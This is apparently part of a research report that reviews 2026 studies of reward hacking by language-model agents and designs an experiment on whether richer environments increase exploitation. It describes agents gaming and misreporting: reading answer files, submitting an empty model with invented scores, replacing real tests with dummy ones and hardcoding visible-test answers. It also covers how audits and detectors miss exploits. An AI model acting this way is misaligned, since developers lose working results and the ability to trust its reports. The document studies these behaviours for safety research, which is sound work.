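**Steps.** A and B differ only in their time limit. B and C have the same limit, but C requires more honest work. Comparing A with C would mix the two effects. The extra work matters because an agent that repairs each fault with probability 0.9 would fix both faults in B 81 percent of the time, but all six in C only 53 percent. The number of tests has to grow with the number of faults. With only ten visible tests, C would have fewer than two per fault, and scorer coverage would probably fall too.

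**Tools.** Comparing A with D shows the effect of adding tools that can't change anything. D and E have the same number of tools, so comparing them shows the effect of the tools' power.

**Decoys.** Comparing A with F isolates the difficulty of finding the fault, because both have the same number of files. Agents will probably spend extra steps reading decoys, so the step limit has to be generous. If honest runs often reach the 40-step limit in F but not in A, the comparison also measures the effect of running out of steps.

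G, A and H contain zero, one and two planted flaws respectively, so any exploit that an audit finds in G must be unplanned. Moving the answer file in A to a less obvious folder would create another version that differs from A only in how visible the flaw is.

Before testing any agents, the experimenter can run a scripted solver that never uses the planted flaws. Its step count should be the same in every version except C and F, where it should rise. If it also rises in D, for example, the new tools have made the task harder to solve honestly, and comparing D with A no longer isolates the effect of the number of tools.

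The pair D and E is the hardest to interpret, because tools with write access may create exploits that nobody planted. For example, an agent that can move files might replace part of the test setup. The experimenter could block each exploit as an audit finds it, but each block also removes some of the power that E was meant to add. For tools that can alter what the scorer reads, the power of the action and the size of the exploit surface can't be fully separated.

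## What tests on language-model agents have found

Five studies published in May and June 2026 examined how language-model agents behave when they can score well without doing the intended work. The studies varied the difficulty of honest solutions, the length of tasks, the available exploits, and the amount of training or search. None was designed to test the complexity claim, and most changed several quantities at once. The newest models tested include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so later models may exploit these environments at different rates.

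### Harder honest solutions

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives an agent 15 minutes with a shell, a Python interpreter and a folder of files. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. The instructions don't mention monitoring. Afterwards, a program uses fixed rules to flag actions in the agent's log, such as changing a scoring script.

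In one task, the agent must find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a metadata file that already listed the identifiers and copied them in two calls. This is environment exploitation. The benchmark also records reward-model exploitation. In a machine-learning task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, noticed that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented performance figures.

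The table gives the percentage of runs flagged as exploits for each of the 13 models, on the standard and hard versions of the tasks.

| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
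| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The exploit rate is higher on the hard versions for all 13 models, and the average rises from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. Thaman concludes that agents turn to exploits when honest solutions become too complex relative to the available shortcuts. The hard versions roughly double the tool calls in an honest run, but they also change the time limits, decoys and hidden checks, so the extra work may not explain the whole increase. Because every model attempted the same tasks, a few hard versions that happened to make exploits more likely could have raised all the models' rates.

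The individual percentages are less certain than the overall increase. Thaman ran each model on ten instances of each task family and counted each of a family's six steps as a separate observation. Steps in the same family have similar data and flaws, so 240 observations contain less information than 240 unrelated tasks would. The stated sample sizes also don't fit some of the results. Ten instances of six steps make 60 observations, so the smallest possible nonzero rate is 1.7 percent, yet the paper reports 0.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3 on the data-processing family.

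The automatic rules may have missed some exploits. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found none, but with a sample that small, nearly 6 percent of unflagged runs could still contain exploits. Eight of the 13 models had exploit rates below that on the standard version, including the two with a rate of zero. The comparison between the standard and hard versions is more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the rules miss a similar share of exploits in both.

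*Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids much of this uncertainty because Roth and colleagues planted the exploits and can detect their use automatically. They tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, with both the solution file and the game bug available. They ran ten games for each combination of model, game and difficulty level, 750 in total. The exploit rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. One exploited game changes a combination's rate by ten percentage points, so only the overall trend is informative.

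Accidental mistakes could explain part of the trend in Tower of Hanoi. The planted bug lets an agent place a larger disk on a smaller one, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model might do this by mistake. The puzzle takes at least seven moves with three disks and at least 127 with seven. If an agent makes this mistake in 1 percent of moves, the chance that it does so at least once in the shortest solution rises from about 7 percent with three disks to about 72 percent with seven.

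This explanation doesn't work for Wordle, because the harder versions allow fewer guesses and so fewer chances to trigger a bug by accident. In one of the hardest games, which allowed two guesses instead of six, the agent read the source code and noticed that the game filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to use this bug, then looked for the answer in the files.

These two studies are good evidence that agents are more likely to exploit a task when it is harder to solve honestly, but a task can become harder without its environment becoming richer. Allowing two guesses in Wordle instead of six, for example, makes the game harder but adds nothing to the environment. If a new tool enriched the environment and made the honest solution easier, the same reasoning would predict fewer exploits.

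### Longer tasks

In the chained version of Thaman's benchmark, each step requires files that the previous step produced. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately at three and four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the jump to the hidden data used to grade the fifth step, because an agent that can't check its work may have more reason to take a shortcut.

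The jump is based on little data. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so its rate at any length can only be a multiple of 20 percent. The average rate at length five was 8.1 percent, or about five chains out of 65.

A longer chain also gives an agent more chances to exploit something, even if its behaviour at each step stays the same. If each model exploited each step in a chain as often as it exploited separate standard tasks, and the steps were independent, about 19 percent of five-step chains would contain an exploit, more than twice the reported average. This rough comparison suggests that agents may have exploited each step less often in chains than in separate tasks. One possible reason is that the chained tasks check whether each file follows from the earlier ones, which removes some shortcuts.

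Chains of much smaller tasks, such as checking dates or counting functions, showed a similar trend, with an average rate of 2.3 percent at length five. These tasks have no special fifth step, so if their rates also jumped at length five, the hidden data couldn't be the whole explanation. However, Thaman says only that the overall trend was similar.

*SpecBench* measures a task's length by the amount of code it requires. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, with one of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run visible tests, each covering a single feature. Hidden tests combine features in ways that the written specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test uses all three in one query.

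The researchers calculated the gap by subtracting the percentage of hidden tests passed from the percentage of visible tests passed. For tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, the largest gap in any run was 21 percentage points. For those over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The researchers also fitted a line to the gap that 90 percent of runs stay below, which rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so most of the variation has other causes.

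Scorer coverage is one likely cause, because it falls steeply as the programs grow.

| Size of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines of code | Average number of visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The largest tasks have about as many visible tests as the smallest but nearly nine times as much code, so their larger gaps could come from thinner testing, program size, or both. To find out whether better tests would help, *SpecBench* added visible tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on a C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Better coverage helped in some cases, but these results give no sign that it would entirely remove the effect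 of size.

When the researchers inspected the programs, they found that agents had usually written features that worked separately but not together, so most of the gap doesn't come from deliberate cheating. The visible tests don't check the combinations, so such a program gets more proxy reward than it should, but an honest programmer of limited skill might write the same one. Differences in skill may also explain why more capable models had smaller gaps, since all the models passed nearly all the visible tests and the stronger ones passed more of the hidden tests. A larger gap on a larger program may therefore reflect the difficulty of writing it as much as any tendency to exploit the tests.

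*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the longest tasks and tested 13 combinations of model and harness. Each of the 20 tasks would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and agents had two to ten. One task was to rewrite the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language. A language model read the record of each of the 1,300 runs and rated how suspicious the agent's actions were. It found an attempted exploit in 13.8 percent of runs and a completed one in the submitted work in 10.2 percent. Fifteen of the 20 tasks had at least one attempted exploit.

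These rates can't show whether long tasks encourage exploitation, because the study has no short versions of its tasks. Some of its other results suggest that factors besides length matter a great deal. In a separate analysis of failed runs on ten of the tasks, 25 of the 61 failures on a Java programming tool involved reward hacking and 24 were timeouts. A task about matching biological networks also had 61 failures, including 29 timeouts, but none involved reward hacking. Agents ran out of time about equally often on both, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. The network task had no visible tests, which may have left agents with less to exploit, but the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

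The harness, the software that connects a model to its tasks, also mattered. In the same analysis, reward hacking accounted for 24 percent of GPT-5.5's failures with OpenAI's Codex harness and 57 percent with an open-source harness called Terminus 2. The share was higher under the harness with shorter runs, as GPT-5.5's median run across the whole study used 0.4 million tokens under Terminus 2 and 4.8 million under Codex. The exact figures are uncertain because the 57 percent is 24 out of 42 failures and GPT-5.5 itself assigned the labels. Even so, the contrast shows that a model's exploit rate can depend heavily on its harness.

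Longer episodes also let an agent remember an exploit and use it again. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the solution file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Two other models never exploited the game in this set-up. The number of exploits in a long episode may therefore depend mainly on how early the agent first discovers one.

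### Adding, hiding and removing exploits

Thaman's experiment gives the most direct evidence that the exploit surface matters, because it added security measures while keeping the models and tasks the same. These measures included removing unnecessary files, randomising file names or intermediate results, checking each step, and protecting the grading code.

| Condition | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
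| No extra security | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% |
| Step checks | 4.4% |
| Fewer accessible files | 4.1% |
| Protected grading | 3.8% |
| All measures together | 0.8% |

The rate without extra security is higher than the 4.6 percent average on standard tasks, presumably because it includes harder or chained tasks. If each measure had removed the same proportion of remaining exploits in combination as it did alone, the combined rate would be about 1.3 percent. The reported 0.8 percent is close to this, so the measures seem to have blocked largely different exploits. Agents still completed about as many tasks, 82.8 percent compared with 83.2 percent.

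This is strong evidence that removing exploits reduces exploitation, at least for agents that aren't trained further in the repaired environment. It doesn't show that richer environments contain more exploits, because the security measures simplified the environment by removing files but also complicated it by adding checks.

Hiding an exploit can also reduce its use. Roth and colleagues varied how hard it was to access the Wordle solution file, using six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At harder levels, the file was deeper in the folders, among more decoys, or encrypted with the key stored elsewhere. For three models, the exploit rate fell steadily as the difficulty increased. The other two read the file in every game at the easiest level and in none at the harder levels.

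One of these steps mainly added folders and decoy files to the environment without changing the game or the solution file, and agents exploited the environment less. This supports the argument that exploits can be harder to find in a larger environment. The result comes from a single game, and the agents were not trained to find the file, so more search might reduce the difference.

How often models exploit an environment also depends on the kind of exploit. In a wider comparison of 12 models on 21 games, Roth and colleagues found that models exploited bugs in the game code in 34.8 percent of trajectories on average. They read a hidden solution in 12.7 percent, read an opponent's private instructions in 17.5 percent and edited an opponent's instructions in 3.8 percent. A single model's rates could differ widely between kinds of exploit. OpenAI's o3 read hidden solutions in 29.1 percent of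 trajectories but never read or edited an opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28 percent.

Other tests of o3 produced different figures. It exploited 11.8 percent of Thaman's standard tasks. Roth and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 hacked the reward in 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The studies defined and detected exploits differently, so we can't use these percentages to rank the environments. But they do suggest that researchers can't measure a model's exploit rate in one environment and apply it to another.

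Tests also have to distinguish exploits that agents attempt from exploits that work. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents submitted 132 completed exploits and received no reward for any of them. One agent rewriting Kubernetes decided after about 25 steps that it could not feasibly complete the task honestly. Passing required at least 3,000 successful tests, so the agent wrote a build script that would erase the real tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones. The benchmark's checks on the tests and build tools caught every such attempt on this task.

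Desai and colleagues report that attempted exploits used between 5 and 45 percent as many tokens as honest work on the same task, which helps explain why agents tried them. But reinforcement learning could not have strengthened these exploits, because they earned no reward. An environment can therefore have a high rate of attempts and still be fairly safe to train in. The finding that no exploit earned reward covers only those the language-model judge recognised. An exploit that passed the tests and that the judge missed would be recorded as an honest success.

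### More training and more search

The tests so far used finished models without optimising them in the test environments. The results show how often a model tries an exploit when it first encounters an environment. This rate affects how soon the exploit would turn up in training, but it doesn't measure what happens after training, which is what the complexity claim is about.

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The developers trained DeepSeek-V3 mainly on example answers and DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. The overall exploit rate was 0.6 percent for V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, and R1-Zero's rate was at least 11 points higher in every task family. But all of the models' training after the base stage differed, so reinforcement learning may not account for the entire difference.

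Other models show a similar pattern. Rates for OpenAI's models rise from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to between 6.8 and 11.8 percent for its reasoning models, which it trained more heavily with reinforcement learning. But the two Claude 4.5 models scored zero on the standard tasks, although Thaman says their training also included reinforcement learning. The amount of reinforcement learning may matter less than what it rewarded and what else the training included.

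In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, in which they trained models and compared their behaviour before and after training. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, so that a language model receives the grid as text and chooses where to move. In some of these environments, the agent receives an observed reward while a hidden reward records whether it behaves as intended.

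The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training algorithm samples a group of attempts, compares their scores and makes the better attempts more likely. Training produced a gap between the two rewards in both worlds that had a separate hidden reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both rewards, with no comparable gap.

In one of these worlds, Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward treats crossing it as unsafe either way. The 14-billion-parameter model ended with about 40 points of observed reward and 25 of hidden reward. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 and 10 in two of three runs. Training widened the gap in this world but seems to have improved hidden reward too, since the untrained models scored so poorly. This differs from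 the overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where true reward rose and then fell.

In the other, Boat Race, agents are supposed to complete laps but earn points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest averaged about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward. A much larger Qwen3 model that completed laps without this training earned only 24 points of observed reward, but 48 of hidden reward. The exploit therefore earned nearly as much observed reward as completing laps, and it was much easier to find.

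Çağatan and Zhao attribute both failures to a lack of exploration. The models quickly found a rewarding strategy and stopped trying others. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Giving the agent a longer memory, or giving the algorithm more precise information about which steps earned reward, didn't prevent it either. A much longer or broader search might eventually find better strategies, in which case more optimisation could improve behaviour.

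As in the single-turn text task, a proxy misled trained models without a rich environment. The experiment doesn't show whether a richer environment would make the problem worse. In the other two training worlds, observed and hidden reward are identical, so no gap could appear. The worlds also differ in their goals and flaws, and the researchers did not arrange them by complexity.

*SpecBench* applied optimisation pressure through search instead of training. An agent repeatedly revised its program, and an outer procedure used the visible tests to choose which version to keep or develop. Extra revisions did not reliably close the gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests. The typical gap grew for some agents later in the search, and the worst gaps often grew too.

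One run shows how this selection can reduce true reward. An agent first wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that recognised the visible test inputs and printed stored answers. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure selected it for its higher visible-test score. The researchers say deliberate exploits were rare.

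### Pressure and environment together

To find out whether a richer environment makes optimisation more harmful, researchers need to vary both the optimisation pressure and the environment, and measure every combination. Thaman's results for the two DeepSeek models come closest to this design.

| Model | Standard | Hard | Increase in percentage points | Hard rate divided by standard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
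| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 | 1.6 |

The hard tasks added 84 exploits per 1,000 runs for R1-Zero, the model trained mainly with reinforcement learning, but only 33 for V3. In relative terms, V3's rate rose more, growing more than sixfold while R1-Zero's grew by a little over half. The absolute increase matters for estimating the number of exploits in deployment, and the relative increase matters for judging whether both factors multiply the risk. The data alone don't show whether reinforcement learning made the models more sensitive to difficulty.

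Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about what happens under equal optimisation pressure. The developers did not train either model on these tasks, and nobody measured how far training had moved the models from a common starting point. The hard versions of the tasks also differ from the standard ones in several ways.

*SpecBench* may contain the data for a better comparison, since its agents searched for many steps on programs of very different sizes. But it reports how the gap changes over search steps for all tasks together, and relates the gap to code size separately. Breaking down the search results by code size would show whether extra search widens the gap more on larger programs, although the fall in test coverage would still complicate the answer.

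The table summarises what each study varied.

| Study | Training or search pressure | Environment | Were the two crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Compared finished models with different training | Task difficulty, chain length and security | Only by comparing existing models on standard and hard tasks |
| Roth and colleagues | Not varied | Game difficulty, type of exploit and how well it was hidden | No |
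| *SpecBench* | Varied search steps and search methods, but not training | Program size and test coverage | No separate search results by program size |
| Desai and colleagues | Not varied | 20 different tasks and several harnesses | No |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Trained models with reinforcement learning and compared them before and after | Four small worlds, not graded by complexity | No |

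## Designing an experiment that could test the claim

An experiment that varies pressure and environment together could use the program-repair tasks described earlier, because their settings can change one at a time.

### The task and the environments

In every version, the goal is to repair two faults in a program so that it works on any valid input. The experiment needs only four of the earlier versions. Basic (version A) has a limit of 40 steps, and Long (B) has a limit of 120. Read-only (D) and Write (E) each add four tools to Basic, but only the tools in Write can change files. Each version contains the planted answer file.

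All four use the same faults, starting model and training recipe. The recipe matters because it changes how soon exploits take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models 325 times on short programming problems with known loopholes. Exploits became dominant sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem or when training began with the easy problems.

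The experiment also needs to test the effect of the honest task's difficulty separately. Thaman and Roth's group found more exploitation on harder tasks, but very easy tasks may encourage it too. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under constraints such as avoiding commas. Part of its reward depended on using the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. This hidden reward reached the halfway mark after 38 training steps when the model had to satisfy every constraint, 47 when only the easiest constraint counted, and 77 when the reward averaged seven constraints. When the honest task was too hard or too easy, the model had little to gain except through the exploit. The company gives one figure per setting, so chance may explain some of the differences.

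To check whether task difficulty explains a difference in exploitation, the experimenter runs the starting policy in a sealed copy of each environment, with the answer file removed and the known exploits blocked. Suppose the policy repairs 60 percent of programs in Basic but only 40 percent in Write. The experimenter can then add a version of Basic with harder faults, where the policy also repairs 40 percent. If exploitation in this version matches exploitation in Write, difficulty is enough to explain the difference between Basic and Write.

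### Two proxies

The programmed proxy is the share of visible tests that pass. The learned proxy is a reward model that takes the final program, the test log and the agent's summary as input. The learned proxy connects the experiment to the 2022 curves, and the programmed one is closer to how developers often train coding agents.

The experimenter has to decide what "the same" learned proxy means across environments. Training each reward model on the same number of comparisons shows what happens when a developer has a fixed labelling budget. Training each one to the same held-out accuracy shows whether the environment still matters when the reward models are equally accurate. The experiment needs both versions to test the prediction that differences between environments disappear once scorer coverage is equal.

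Experimenters can also plant flaws in a learned proxy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed that injects known biases into a language-model judge. For example, a small bonus for confident summaries would give the policy the same flaw to exploit in every environment.

### Setting the pressure

For best-of-n, the five pressure levels could be n = 1, 4, 16, 32 and 64, which range from zero to about 3.2 nats. One pool of episodes can serve all five. Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each test prompt and used an estimator from the WebGPT paper that averages over every possible subset of n. To apply it, sort the N episodes on a task by proxy score. The episode ranked i from the bottom is the best of a random n with probability

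C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four episodes and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The average true reward, weighted by these probabilities, is the estimate for best-of-n.

For reinforcement learning, the experimenter saves a checkpoint whenever the policy reaches a preset trajectory KL divergence, and records the rarity of its scores as a second measure of pressure. Each environment needs more than one training run. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and recorded the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. On average, the median step for five of a recipe's runs differed by 24 percent from the median for the other five. With only one run per environment, an experimenter could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of complexity.

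### Choosing the ground truth

Every estimate of true reward has blind spots, and they matter more when the agent can alter the evidence.

It is practical to score every episode with a gold reward model. But if the agent has edited the test log, the gold model scores the episode using the edited log. The gold model can also share the proxy's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scorers, describes policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policies' outputs fooled the gold judge as well, and won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

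Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of any single model's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three models from different developers and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The panel and the training judge applied the same criteria, so the gap between their scores isolates the training judge's mistakes but can't reveal flaws in the criteria. *Checking the Checkers* reports a case where training used a strong judge, but judges working without the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts.

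**Hidden tests** measure whether the program works, but only if they run on a separate machine and take nothing from files that the agent can edit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle in one file, which was to combine some numbers to reach a target, and its test in another. One 3-billion-parameter model learned to change the target to a number it could reach. A hidden test that read the target from the edited file would have accepted all these answers. The researchers caught them by checking against the original puzzle.

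Even well-protected tests don't detect damage outside the program or exploits that accompany a working repair. Deng and colleagues let models write their own test function, and counted a correct program as a hack if its test function would also have accepted a useless placeholder. If they had used only hidden tests, that program would have received full marks.

The simulator's state shows exactly which files changed, whatever the agent writes in its summary. The agent must not have access to the recording software. Someone must also decide in advance which changes count as bad, so the record may show an unforeseen kind of damage that doesn't lower any score.

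**Planted flaws** allow automatic and nearly certain detection, but only of exploits that use those flaws. They may also be unusually easy to exploit. *From Rebound to Remedy* used a testbed that gave models write access to their own evaluator, and cautions that production systems typically don't do this. Planted flaws are therefore better for comparing environments than for estimating how often agents would exploit real flaws.

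Human audits can catch exploits that nobody expected. But auditors tire, and they can miss much more in a 120-step trajectory than in a 40-step one. They also need an accurate record of what happened. An audit should include episodes that the automatic rules did not flag, and it can also identify false alarms among those they did. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms in which the agent had listed a directory without using what it found.

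Hidden tests run on a clean machine are the best main measure of true reward for this experiment. State records can reveal exploits and side effects, and human audits of random and unusually high-scoring episodes can help estimate what the automatic measures miss. The gold reward model is useful mainly for comparison with the 2022 results.

### Blind spots that grow with complexity

An audit that misses the same share of exploits in every environment understates exploitation in all of them, but one that misses a larger share in more complex environments can hide the effect of complexity on exploitation. Suppose agents exploit Basic in 10 percent of episodes and Write in 20 percent. If the audit catches 90 percent of exploits in Basic but only 45 percent in Write, where there are more ways to hide a change, the measured rate is 9 percent in both.

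The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the true exploit rate is 10 percent in both environments and the audit catches every exploit but also flags some honest solutions because they look strange. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of honest episodes in Basic and 10 percent in Write, the reported rates are 11.8 and 19 percent.

The experimenter can correct for both errors by measuring them. A scripted agent carries out known exploits and known honest repairs in each environment, and the audit classifies them without knowing which is which. If s is the share of exploits that it catches and f is the share of honest episodes that it wrongly flags, then

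true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

In the first example, this gives 0.09/0.9 = 10 percent for Basic and 0.09/0.45 = 20 percent for Write. The correction depends on which exploits were scripted, so if agents in Write invent exploits that are harder to detect than the scripted ones, the corrected rate will still be too low.

### Putting scores on one scale

Raw hidden-test scores aren't comparable if one environment makes honest work harder. The experimenter can rescale each environment's true reward so that the starting policy scores 0 and a competent honest solution scores 1:

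S = (x − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀).

Here x is the policy's average hidden-test score, x₀ is the starting policy's average and x₁ is the average for competent honest work. If x₀ is 40 percent and x₁ is 90 percent in Basic, a policy that passes 65 percent of hidden tests scores 0.5. If they are 20 and 80 percent in Write, a policy that passes 50 percent also scores 0.5. A negative score means that optimisation has made the policy worse than the starting policy.

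A fair upper anchor, set as a score of 1, is the average result of skilled programmers, or of a strong model, working in the sealed copy with the same tools and step limit. *SpecBench* supplies a reference program for each task that passes all the visible and hidden tests. That program could serve as the anchor instead, but it would be less fair because a perfect program may be out of reach within 40 steps.

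Episodes in which a trained agent happened not to cheat would give a misleading upper anchor. Roth and colleagues report this kind of figure, which they call the hack-free win rate. Suppose an agent can honestly win 80 percent of easy games and 20 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it cheats in every hard game, its hack-free win rate is 80 percent, although it could honestly win only 50 percent of all games.

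The scale becomes unstable when the anchors are close together. If the starting policy passes 85 percent of hidden tests and competent work passes 90 percent, one percentage point changes the score by 0.2. Harder faults would prevent this. Aouad and colleagues instead divided gains by a fixed standard deviation of the gold reward, which doesn't require an anchor for competent work. But if each environment used its own standard deviation, the same improvement would look smaller in environments where the starting policy's results varied more.

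### Equal pressure and equal compute

Agents may learn less in a harder environment. An agent that has learned little will find few exploits, so its environment will look safe. The invented exploit rates below show how this could reverse the result.

| Comparison | Basic | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Equal compute: 500 GPU-hours each | 20% (at 12 nats) | 8% (at 4 nats) |
| Equal pressure: 4 nats each | 3% | 8% |

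At equal compute, Write looks safer because training has moved its agent only a third as far, but it looks worse at equal pressure. The experimenter should publish both rows, since the equal-compute comparison matters to a developer with a fixed budget and the equal-pressure comparison bears on the complexity claim.

### Frequency, size and severity

An agent that runs out of steps and leaves the program broken scores badly but may have done no harm, so a lower score does not by itself show a safety risk. A correct run can also be exploitative, which is why Thaman grades correctness and exploitation separately. An experiment should therefore report three things.

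**Frequency** is the share of episodes that contain an exploit. **Size** is how much lower the true reward is for an exploit than for honest work on the same fault. If 20 percent of episodes lose 0.5 each in one environment and 10 percent lose 1.0 each in another, the average score falls by 0.1 in both, even though the failures differ in frequency and size. For this reason, *SpecBench* reports the 90th percentile of its gap alongside a typical value.

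**Severity** is the harm that an episode does beyond failing at its task. The experimenter could use the state records to grade each episode: no outside effect, damage that the user can easily undo, permanent loss of the user's files, or interference with systems outside the project. Hidden tests can't measure severity because they run only on the repaired program. The environment also has to contain something whose loss would matter, such as a folder of unrelated documents. That folder should be the same in all four environments, or severity will differ simply because some environments contain more to damage.

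Severe failures may be too rare to compare directly. If 435 episodes contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

### Testing whether the curve changes

The experimenter has a scaled score for each environment at each pressure level, and fits one curve per environment. For best-of-n, a natural first choice is the 2022 formula with a separate α and β for each environment. A second version uses the same α and β for all four. The experimenter fits both versions to most of the faults and uses them to predict the scores on the rest. If separate constants give better predictions, the curve depends on the environment. The estimated peak, d = α/(2β), then shows whether true reward starts to fall earlier in the richer environment. If the scores never fall within the tested range, the data give at best a lower limit on the peak's location.

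The same method works for reinforcement learning with the other 2022 formula, except that the experimenter should hold out whole training runs rather than individual checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run are affected by the same chance events, so they are not independent tests. Each comparison should also include a curve with a sudden drop, since neither 2022 formula can describe the abrupt discovery of an exploit.

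Exploit rates need a separate analysis because rescaling sets every starting score to zero, which hides differences that existed before optimisation. Suppose the exploit rate rises from 2 to 5 percent in Basic and from 4 to 14 percent in Write. The gap between them grows from 2 points to 9, so the interaction between optimisation and environment is 7 points. If the gap had stayed at 2 points, Write would still have had a higher exploit rate at equal optimisation pressure, but more optimisation would not have increased the effect of the environment.

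### How many episodes

The required number of episodes depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To distinguish exploit rates p₁ and p₂ with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

episodes, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 5 and 10 percent, this gives 435. If both environments instead had a rate of 5 percent, 435 episodes in each would put the difference within about 3 points of zero, which would be enough to rule out a 5-point increase.

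Four environments and five pressure levels make 20 combinations, or 8,700 episodes. Thaman reports costs of $5 to $50 per episode with frontier models, so the total would be $43,500 to $435,000, excluding training. That estimate covers one proxy and one optimisation method.

An interaction is harder to detect because the test compares four rates instead of two. Suppose the rate rises from 5 to 10 percent in Basic and from 5 to 15 percent in Write. Detecting the extra 5-point rise in Write using only these four combinations takes about 980 episodes per combination. The full experiment then needs 19,600 episodes and costs $98,000 to $980,000. Fitting a curve through all five pressure levels could reduce the number of episodes needed, if the curve has the right shape.

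Best-of-n adds to the cost because each selected episode at n = 64 is the best of 64 attempts. At that setting, 435 independent selections take 27,840 episodes per environment, or about $139,000 at the lowest price. Averaging over subsets could roughly halve this in simple cases, but high values of n are still practical only with cheap models.

With reinforcement learning, the main problem is that episodes from the same training run resemble each other. If the policy finds the answer file in one run but not in another, a thousand episodes from each still give only two observations of whether training leads to that discovery. The usual correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per run and ρ is the correlation between episodes from the same run. With five runs of 87 episodes and a modest ρ of 0.05, the 435 episodes are equivalent to about 82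 independent ones. At that correlation, adding episodes to the five runs could never raise the equivalent above 5/0.05 = 100. Matching 435 independent episodes would take at least 22 runs per environment.

Training could cost more than testing. Deng and colleagues trained models of at most 4 billion parameters to write short programs, and their 325 runs took around 9,000 GPU-hours, or about 28 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, 22 runs in each of four environments would take about 2,400 GPU-hours, and agents that take 40 or 120 steps would need far more.

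### What a cheaper pilot could settle

A pilot could compare Basic and Write at three pressure levels and look only for a large effect. Distinguishing rates of 5 and 30 percent takes about 36 episodes per combination, or 216 episodes for all six, which would cost $1,080 to $10,800 before training. A pilot this small can't show that there is no effect, because if the true rates were 5 and 10 percent, it would detect the difference only about one time in eight.

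The pilot can also show whether the chosen model learns to cheat at all. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models in their puzzle environment, and only two learned to cheat. If the model never cheats in either environment, the full experiment would be expensive and would find no difference in cheating between them.

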